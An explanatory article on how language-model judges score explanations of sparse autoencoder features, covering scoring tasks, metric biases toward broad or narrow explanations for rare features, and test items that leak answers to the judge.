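# How language model judges of feature explanations can mislead researchers

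## How a language model scores a feature's explanation

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activated a particular part of the network and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the judge, uses that description to predict where the same part will be active in new text. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score. Researchers compute thousands of these scores and use them to argue that one way of dividing a network into parts is better than another, or to decide which parts to study further. How well the scores support these uses depends on what they measure, which depends on the details of the test.

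### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers for each one. A feature is a single number that researchers track in this computation, and its value on a token is called its activation. The simplest feature is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are hard to describe because they are active in several unrelated kinds of text.

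A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to get around this. It turns the list of numbers at one point inside the model into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and each feature has a fixed direction. The SAE then rebuilds the original list by multiplying each feature's activation by its direction and adding the results to a constant. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and too much activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild the list at each token from only a few features. The whole set of features is called the dictionary.

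Dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A person who spent one minute on each of the remaining features and worked 2,000 hours a year would need close to a century to review them all.

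The idea of using a language model for this work came from research on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. SAE features were more promising to explain than neurons, and cheaper scoring made the method practical. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

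### One feature from start to finish

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a real SAE feature. They first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active. This feature was active in "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", among other passages. This step misses some rare features. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, an average of 15% per layer were not active anywhere in the 10 million tokens.

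Next, the explainer sees 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets surround the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their strengths. The explainer wrote that the example feature responds to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

The passages the explainer sees strongly affect what it writes. When it saw only the strongest examples for another feature, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it described buffers and zones, but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The judge picked out activating passages with an accuracy of 0.74 using the narrow description and 0.93 using the broad one. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples instead produced the better description, which was clear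 and scored 0.89. The wider sample produced a muddled description about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54.

Paulo and colleagues then build a test set of 100 passages on which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 on which it is inactive. The judge reads the explanation and five shuffled passages at a time, and returns a list such as 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The score measures how well these answers match the recorded activations.

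### What the judge has to do

Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, is the most demanding task for the judge. The judge has to predict how strongly the feature is active on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the original set-up, in which GPT-4 wrote its explanation after being given the five excerpts with the highest activations, out of 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each.

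*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies a cheaper version of this method to SAE features. GPT-4 writes an explanation from five text fragments that strongly activate the feature, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The strongly activating fragments are included because a random sample this small would contain strong activations only for the most common features. This mixture, called top-and-random sampling, also affects the score.

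In detection, the judge is given whole, unmarked passages and labels each one 1 if it activates the feature or 0 if it doesn't, rather than predicting activations token by token. In an example from the prompt of Paulo and colleagues, the explanation is about positions in American football, particularly the tight end. A passage on "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" should get a 1, and a line about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0.

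Fuzzing returns to tokens, but with a yes-or-no question. The judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and says whether every marked token fits the explanation. In the football example, marking "running backs" would be right, while marking "about" and "men" would be wrong. How researchers choose the wrong marks can reveal the answer to the judge. EleutherAI originally marked inactive tokens in passages on which the feature was active, matching the average number of marks per passage. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that in the stored runs of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the wrong marks are in passages on which the feature is not active at all.

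Detection and fuzzing are popular in large part because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring explanations for 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge costs $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation costs about $3,600, or $18,700 if the judge has to process the text one token at a time.

A judge can also score with a rubric. Templeton and colleagues showed Claude 3 Opus text that activated a feature and asked it to rate the feature from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 ("cleanly identifies the activating text"). They collected about 1,000 ratings per feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which proposes a new kind of explainer, includes a 1-to-5 rubric for whether the explanation gives one clear, specific account of the marked spans. Under its instructions, the judge must be strict with vague words such as "things" or "terms".

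| Task | What the judge sees with the explanation | What the judge returns | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage, token by token | A predicted activation for each token | Correlation |
| Detection | Unmarked passages | Yes or no for each passage | Accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC |
| Fuzzing | Passages with marked tokens | Yes or no for each set of marks | Accuracy, balanced accuracy or AUROC |
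| Rubric rating | Text on which the feature is active | A grade, such as 0–3 or 1–5 | Average or distribution of grades |

In simulation, detection and fuzzing, researchers check the judge's answers against the network's recorded activations. They can't check a rubric rating this way, because the judge is told that the feature is active on the text and gives its opinion of how well the explanation matches. A rubric that covers only activating text also doesn't measure how often the explanation describes text on which the feature is inactive.

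The same explanation can score very differently on different tasks. Paulo and colleagues report a feature explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised a marked "is" as such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, because almost any English sentence might contain one. Another explanation, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because predicting which parts of an address activate the feature is much harder than telling a marked web address from marked ordinary words.

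### SAEBench's fourteen passages

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, and its automated interpretability test is a version of detection. For each dictionary they sample 1,000 features that are active at least sometimes. A language model writes an explanation of each feature from its strongest passages and from others drawn with probability proportional to their activation. The test set then has fourteen passages:

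- ten drawn at random
- two on which the feature is most strongly active
- two drawn in proportion to activation.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the shuffled passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is the share of the fourteen predictions that are correct, so each wrong one lowers the score by about seven percentage points. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a judge that predicted "inactive" every time would still score 71%.

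Other papers use smaller or larger test sets. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive passages per feature, and hides from the judge which SAE each feature came from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 150 passages per feature: 50 active, 50 random inactive, and 50 inactive passages that are meant to be hard because a similar feature is active on them. It also has two models take turns as explainer and judge, so neither scores its own explanations.

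### Counting right and wrong answers

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. To see how the usual measures work, suppose a feature is active on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river, and the explainer has written "the word 'bank' or 'banks'". Of the 20 passages in the test set, five activate the feature and seven others mention a bank that holds money. The judge predicts that the feature is active on four of the five river passages, six of the seven money passages, and no others.

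| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says yes | 4 | 6 |
| Judge says no | 1 | 9 |

Everything else follows from those four numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of active passages that get a yes | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | Share of inactive passages that get a no | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Precision | Share of yes answers that are correct | 4/10 = 0.40 |
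| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.70 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy gives the active and inactive passages equal total weight, however many there are of each, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. F1 does not count the nine correct "no" answers. Some judges return a probability instead of a yes or no, and researchers often score these with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half.

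The "bank" explanation is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. An explanation can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "don't" has high precision but misses half the pattern.

Templeton and colleagues' terms differ from those in the table above. Their "specificity" is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which is sensitivity in the table. Their "sensitivity" is how reliably the feature is active on text that matches the interpretation, which corresponds to precision. They say their "sensitivity" was hard to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way.

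Simulation needs a measure for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Take the passage "We sat on the bank", with true activations of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 8 on its five words and predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Write a for the true values, p for the predictions, and ā and p̄ for their means. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

and comes to 0.97. Now add "The bank raised its rates", where the feature is inactive throughout but the judge predicts 10 on "bank". Over all ten words the correlation drops to 0.62. The measure ignores scale: a judge that predicted 5 in place of 10 both times would get exactly the same result.

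### Explanation error and judge error

The balanced accuracy of 0.70 in the invented case reflects two kinds of mistake. The explanation is wrong about the seven money passages, since each contains the word "bank" and none activates the feature. The test is meant to find these explanation errors. There were also two judge errors, where the judge's answer did not match a correct reading of the explanation. The judge missed one river bank, and it said no to a money passage that contains the word.

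A judge that applied the explanation correctly would have answered yes to all twelve passages containing the word. Sensitivity would then be 1.00, specificity 0.53 and balanced accuracy 0.77, so on balance the judge's mistakes lowered the explanation's score. But one mistake raised it. The judge answered no to a money passage where the explanation called for a yes, and this counted as correct because the feature was not active on that passage.

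Researchers see only the total score, but they can get some idea of how much of it comes from the judge by changing the judge while keeping the explanation and the passages fixed. Any difference in the score must then come from the judge. EleutherAI ran this comparison and found that the judge's size affected both detection and fuzzing scores, although different judges' scores still rose and fell together. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B for the same explanations, while the two gave similar detection and fuzzing scores. EleutherAI also looked at individual fuzzing answers and found that the judge did very badly on the wrongly marked passages. The group suspected that the task was too hard for the judge, in which case the errors would come from the judge rather than the explanations.

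A score is reliable if measuring again gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A judge that consistently favors long explanations could also return the same score every time, though the score would partly measure length. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests only the reliability of these scores and calls it a precondition for any claim about validity. This seems right, because we can't learn much about a particular feature from a score that changes with an arbitrary choice of passages, whatever the score was supposed to measure.

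### Three claims behind a high score

The most modest claim is that the explanation fits the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) states the strict version, in which a neuron is active on every input that refers to the concept in the explanation and on no others. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test this claim directly, but only for the kinds of text in the test set.

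An explanation can fit a feature well even if the feature doesn't stand for one clean concept. The broad explanation of the "buffer" feature scored 0.93 on detection and 0.95 on fuzzing, yet it describes protective barriers together with a television vampire slayer. It predicts the activations well because it lists several unrelated things. A test of prediction doesn't penalise that, whereas the *SAEVerbalizer* rubric includes an explicit question about it.

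Scores give the weakest support to the strongest claim, that the network learned the concept and uses it, because they concern only which inputs coincide with a feature's activity. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, but an explanation that mentions only full stops would score the same either way. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat influence on behaviour as a separate claim with its own experiments. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

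A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output when its activity is hard to explain. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a researcher who discarded low-scoring features would have missed it.

### Who relies on the scores

Researchers who design dictionaries compare average scores. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE, reports simulation scores for 1,000 features from each dictionary and finds a small improvement over an earlier type. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 dictionaries, but warn that different designs are often hard to tell apart using automated interpretability. Averaging can remove much of the noise in single scores, but it does not correct a fault in the test that favours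 one dictionary over another.

Researchers who design explainers can make a cleaner comparison by keeping the features fixed and varying only the explanations. Lee and colleagues did this with five prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, a simpler prompt raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, scores did not differ significantly between prompts overall.

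Wrong scores matter most to people who choose individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that steering a model, tracing a circuit of connected features and inspecting features by hand all start with picking particular features, where a scoring error can't average out as it can over many features. On Neuronpedia, the page for a feature shows its explanation, the model that wrote it, a place for scores and a tool for steering. The page for neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small lists no scores for GPT-4 Turbo's explanation, which is that "Neuron 4" responds to nothing in particular.

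## What the scoring formulas reward

Even if a judge read every explanation perfectly, a bad explanation could still get a high score because of the scoring formula. Some formulas barely penalise an explanation that covers far too much text, and others don't penalise one that covers too little. How much this matters depends on how rare the feature is and on how researchers choose the test passages.

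### The pets neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that the evaluation methods of 19 studies, which look very different, all compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector, a, holds the feature's activation on each input. The concept vector, c, records whether each input contains the concept in the explanation, as a number from 0 to 1. In detection, c is the judge's yes-or-no answers, and in simulation it is the predicted activations. Human raters or a labelled dataset can also supply it. Because the score is a function of a and c, researchers can study the function by itself, using correct labels.

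Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of an imaginary neuron that is active on pets. The test set has pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The explanation "dog" gives c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" gives a 1 for every picture. They compute recall, precision and IoU (intersection over union, the number of inputs where both lists have a 1 divided by the number where at least one does). Balanced accuracy can be computed from the same labels.

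| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanations "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, because recall depends only on the pictures that activate the neuron. Many studies measure recall under another name. When researchers show people a neuron's strongest inputs and ask whether the explanation fits, the share of yes answers is the recall, so a vague enough explanation gets a perfect score.

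Balanced accuracy works well on these six pictures. If we add 594 photographs of cars, none of which activates the neuron or fits any of the four explanations, recall, precision and IoU stay the same. But the balanced accuracy of "animal" rises from 0.5 to 0.997, because the explanation is now wrong about 3 of 597 inactive pictures instead of 3 of 3. "Dog" stays at 0.83, so it now scores lower than "animal", although the cars provide no evidence about which explanation is better.

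### Removing labels and adding them

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests of the formulas. Both start with a neuron and a concept that describes it well. The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the concept vector to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s as before, which imitates one that is too broad. Neither test changes the activations. A good formula should give a lower score after either change.

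Each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a fall counts only if it exceeds 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls in more than 90% of cases on both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons come from eight settings, six with image models and two with GPT-2. The simulated neurons match their concept perfectly and differ only in how often they are active, from about half of all inputs down to one in 10,000.

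| Metric | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 100% | 54% | 60% |
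| AUROC | 95% | 100% | 59% | 60% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 100% | 60% | 44% |
| Precision | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

Of the 18 metrics, only the five at the top of the table pass. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting each list's mean, and AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. The other seven metrics, including rank correlation and reversed versions of balanced accuracy and AUROC, fail or give inconclusive results. Plain correlation passes easily, but it doesn't pass with top-and-random sampling, which is how researchers usually compute simulation scores.

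A failure on the extra-labels test usually means that the score falls by too little to notice. In one image classifier, adding the extra labels lowered balanced accuracy by more than 0.0001 for nearly every output neuron, but by more than 0.001 for only 23% of them and by more than 0.01 for only 4%. With unlimited data, balanced accuracy would therefore rank the correct explanation above the broad one, but with a test set of 200 passages the difference would be too small to distinguish from noise.

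The random labels stand in for real mistakes, and Oikarinen and colleagues checked them by replacing each ImageNet class with its smallest superclass in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics passed and failed, but the failing ones did noticeably better with superclasses. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons instead of none, and AUROC fell for 52% instead of 17%. The random labels therefore seem to overstate the problem somewhat, perhaps because a real superclass often has more than twice as many members as the class.

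The table has other limitations. None of the eight settings uses SAE features. In the two that use hidden-layer neurons, the "correct" concept is the one with the highest IoU, which favors IoU and F1. F1 also did poorly in one setting, where removing half the labels lowered it for only 57% of neurons. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since cosine similarity passes even though adding the same constant to every activation can ruin it. Correlation doesn't have this weakness, and it also came first when Oikarinen and colleagues ranked the metrics on neurons of known function.

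### Why rare features are the hard case

The failures occur mostly with rare features. Balanced accuracy passed the extra-labels test for every neuron in the two bird-image settings, which include only concepts found in at least 5% of the images, but it passed less than 10% of the time for the GPT-2 neurons. The simulated neurons show the same pattern without the complications of real data. The table below shows how much each score drops when an otherwise perfect explanation fits twice as many inputs as it should.

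| Metric | Active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation (rescaled to 0–1) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.1000 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.0556 | 0.0051 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.0293 | 0.0027 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

If a feature is active on a fraction γ of inputs, and the labels mark all of those inputs plus an equal number of inactive ones, accuracy is γ lower than with perfect labels and balanced accuracy is γ / (2(1 − γ)) lower. Both drops approach zero as γ does. F1 falls by a third whatever γ is, because it doesn't count correct "no" answers, which make up nearly the whole dataset when the feature is rare.

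EleutherAI's "stop" feature is active on that word after "don't" or "won't". In a worked example with invented numbers, the feature is active on 100 of 100,000 passages (0.1%). The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits 1,000 passages (1%), including all 100 active ones. A more specific explanation, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", fits 95 of the active passages and no others. It misses the remaining five because their writers left out the apostrophe.

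| Measure, over all 100,000 passages | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9955 | 0.975 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Correlation (activations of 0 or 1) | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Nine out of ten passages that fit the broad explanation don't activate the feature. But these 900 mistakes are only 0.9% of the 99,900 inactive passages, so specificity is 0.991 and balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity (1) and specificity, is about 0.995. The broad explanation therefore scores higher than the other one on balanced accuracy. With yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so it ranks the two explanations in the same order.

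Real SAE features are about this rare. Paulo and colleagues report that most are active in less than 0.1% of the data they collected. They also point out that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context, because the passages are unlikely to contain the word. In the "stop" example, a test set with 100 random inactive passages has a 40% chance of containing no misleading "stop". The chance is 91% with SAEBench's ten random passages. A perfect judge would give the broad explanation full marks 96% of the time with the four inactive passages in *Beyond Token Scale*.

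Changing the formula without changing the passages does not help. In a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the broad explanation's precision would average about 0.99, and F1 would be just as high. *Beyond Token Scale* uses a harmonic mean, as F1 does, but of the share of active passages that the explanation matches and the share of inactive passages that it rejects. For a rare feature, both shares can be close to 1 even when precision in ordinary text is very low. F1, IoU and AUPRC passed the two label tests on datasets with the natural mix of inputs, and they keep their advantage only on such datasets.

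*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls the SAEBench score the "average precision" of the judge's predictions, but the formula it gives is for accuracy. A reader who took the name literally would expect the score to penalise broad explanations much more than it does.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC are still useful for checking whether an explanation separates a feature's passages from ordinary text, and many explanations fail even that test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, changing how the SAE handles a few extreme activations raised the average AUROC on one model from 0.551, hardly better than chance, to 0.732. AUROC is informative at that level, but much less useful for comparing two explanations that both score 0.95.

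### How top-and-random sampling hides broad explanations

Simulation scores use correlation, which passes both label tests, but the choice of passages prevents them from catching the "stop" explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues use a version of top-and-random sampling that takes 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random. With this sampling, every strongly activating passage for the "stop" feature would contain the word. About 80% of the time, none of the random passages would contain a misleading "stop", and the correlation would be 1. A single misleading passage would lower it to 0.96, whereas the correlation over the whole collection is 0.31.

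EleutherAI had noticed the same thing about simulation, which it described as biased toward recall. A simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues think this also explains why Huang and colleagues had earlier found that neuron explanations with very high simulation scores had fairly low F1 scores.

Details of the procedure can make the bias worse. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires even the random fragments to have "non-zero variation", meaning that the feature's activation must change somewhere in the fragment. Taken literally, this excludes every fragment on which the feature is inactive throughout. Only the inactive tokens of fragments that activate the feature can then show that an explanation is too broad, and a second "stop" is unlikely to appear in the same 64 tokens.

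Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, build a detector of AI-written text from features whose explanations score at least 0.7, so that an auditor can read the reasons for a decision. Their judge sorts 50 documents into bands by how strongly each one activates the feature, with a separate band for inactive documents. The score is the rank correlation between the judge's bands and the true ones. It tests whether an explanation puts the sampled documents in the right order, but it is a weak test of how often the explanation fits documents that don't activate the feature. An auditor would need to know how often that happens before treating a phrase as a sign of AI writing.

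Researchers can fix this by weighting each passage by the number of passages it represents. Suppose they test the "stop" explanation on all 100 active passages and on 1,000 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Each sampled inactive passage then represents 99.9 inactive passages in the collection. On average, about nine of the 1,000 will contain "stop", and these represent about 900 passages. The estimated precision is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.10, which is correct. The same weights work for F1 and correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers who make this correction, a simple use of importance sampling, can oversample strongly activating inputs without failing the extra-labels test.

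Weighting removes the bias, but a small sample can still give a very inaccurate estimate. With 100 inactive passages instead of 1,000, each stands for 999. The estimated precision is 1 if none of them contains "stop", which happens 40% of the time, and 0.09 if one does. A balanced test set of the usual size is therefore too small to measure the precision of a rare feature's explanation.

Researchers can also look for inactive passages that are likely to expose the fault. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions in the model. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a related score. For each feature, researchers find the others that are active on the most similar sets of texts, pair a passage for the feature with a passage for one of these neighbours, and count how often the judge picks the feature's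 own passage as the better match for the explanation. If the explanation fits both features equally well, the judge should get about half of the pairs right. The paper also offers a correction that takes little compute, which divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its explanation. This seems crude, because a score of 0.9 becomes 0.3 if three features share a description, however accurate the description is. Scores from difficult passages also depend on which neighbours the researchers pick, so they cannot replace an estimate of precision in ordinary text.

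### Activation frequency in real dictionaries

How a feature's frequency affects its explanation's score depends on what else stays the same. If explanations for rare and common features are too broad by the same factor, explanations for rare features get higher balanced accuracy, AUROC, accuracy and top-and-random correlation, while precision, F1 and IoU don't change and ordinary correlation hardly does. If each explanation instead fits every active passage and 0.9% of inactive ones, balanced accuracy is 0.9955 at any frequency, but precision falls from 0.93 for a feature active on 10% of passages to 0.53 at 1% and 0.10 at 0.1%. F1, IoU and ordinary correlation also fall.

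This could affect comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features get higher scores. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found that features in wider dictionaries tend to be active less often. We should expect this when the number of active features per token stays fixed as the dictionary grows. Suppose every explanation matches all the passages where its feature is active, but matches ten times as many passages in total. The explanation of a feature active on 1% of passages would have a balanced accuracy of 0.955, and the explanation of one active on 0.1% would have 0.9955. A larger dictionary could gain four points this way with explanations that are no better. We don't know whether this accounts for any of the real difference, because larger dictionaries may also have features that are easier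 to describe.

There is little direct evidence. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) report the most relevant measurement in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model examples of text that activates a feature, had it write similar text and checked whether the feature was active on the result. The success rate was almost unrelated to how often the feature activates, with a correlation of −0.06. But this rate describes the feature rather than an explanation of it. They also dropped the rarest features, those with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled.

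Other studies address related questions but don't answer this one. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results separately for each frequency range because baseline accuracy depends on frequency, but its predictions come from text embeddings, not explanations. *Llama Scope* states that features active too often are likely to be uninterpretable, and sets a goal of having fewer than 2% of features active on more than a tenth of tokens. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 141 fairly rare features of a protein model, and 17 passed. They chose this frequency range after an earlier sampling design found nothing, and their judge had to pick the odd one out of five examples without any explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a similar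 task and found accuracy up to 20% higher on a feature's strongest activations than on its weakest, but this comparison concerns how strongly a feature is active, not how often.

The rarest features often get no score. The protocol in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* skips any feature that is active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments (0.04%). The average score therefore excludes the features for which random passages are the weakest check.

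### When narrow explanations win

Precision has the opposite bias. In the pets example, "cat" has perfect precision even though it misses two of the three active pictures. Removing labels at random does not change the precision of the simulated neurons. For the real neurons, it lowered precision in 46% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers rarely score explanations on precision alone, but tests with generated text come close. A language model reads the explanation and writes passages to match, and the score depends on whether these activate the feature. Given the explanation "dog", the model writes about dogs, and every passage activates the pets neuron. The test doesn't show that the neuron also responds to cats. Some versions compare the generated passages with a general dataset, which they treat as lacking the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some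 of the dataset will contain the concept, so the concept vector has missing labels. Researchers therefore need metrics that tolerate missing labels, such as the difference in average activation between the two groups, but these metrics also tolerate narrow explanations.

Generated text is good at exposing explanations that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia explains as web development instructions. Passages written from that explanation did not activate the feature at all. A narrower explanation, about the Dart programming language and objects such as "package:flutter", produced passages with high activations. For another feature, *SAEExplainer* replaced the published explanation, third-person singular verbs, with the word "Hates" in film titles. The generated passages are good evidence against the old explanations, but they can't show that the new ones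 are complete. The "Hates" explanation would pass the same test even if the feature also responded to the word in song titles.

The method can also fail to catch explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI warns that a model asked to write examples for the "stop" feature might write only sentences with "don't" and never produce "won't". Similarly, a model given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" may repeatedly write "don't stop". The explanation would then score well because of the phrases the model tends to produce.

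Tian and colleagues generate text from a feature's examples instead of from an explanation, and their results suggest that broad explanations are common in practice. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the generated text less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to descriptions that are sometimes too general and imprecise. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to everything resembling its examples. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the similar passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The generated text doesn't seem to be the cause, because in a blind check people rated 79% of the passages that didn't activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% of those that did. For these features, even an explanation that described the examples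 perfectly would have poor precision.

The two kinds of test miss opposite kinds of error, so an obvious remedy is to combine them. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text and then computing F1, as Huang and colleagues did. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its reversed version also passed both label tests at every frequency, although each measure alone fails one of the tests. The combined F1 still depends on what the language model writes. If it writes mostly typical examples of a concept, precision will be higher on generated text than on ordinary text, where many passages that fit an explanation are not typical.

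## Scores earned without reading the explanation

The previous section assumed that the judge reads each explanation correctly. But in some test sets, the way researchers build the items reveals the answers, so a judge could score well without an explanation.

Researchers had already found this fault in tests of natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it did well because the crowd workers who wrote them had fallen into habits. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradicting hypothesis was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and a classifier can learn to associate "not" with contradiction. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural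 Language Inference* (2018) argued that inference should depend on both sentences, and tested for this by hiding the premise.

Chen applied the same idea to explanation scores. An explanation-free rule answers test items using only how they were built: which tokens are marked, where they are in the passage, and which passage they belong to. It uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text. If such a rule scores as high as the judge on the same items, the judge's score alone isn't evidence about the explanation, even if the judge read it carefully.

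Chen therefore requires the judge to beat the best rule from a list chosen beforehand when given the real explanation. The judge must also fail to beat that rule when given a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. Earlier studies could not have detected the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores vary between pipeline settings, but a clue present in every setting adds no variation. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the network but not the items.

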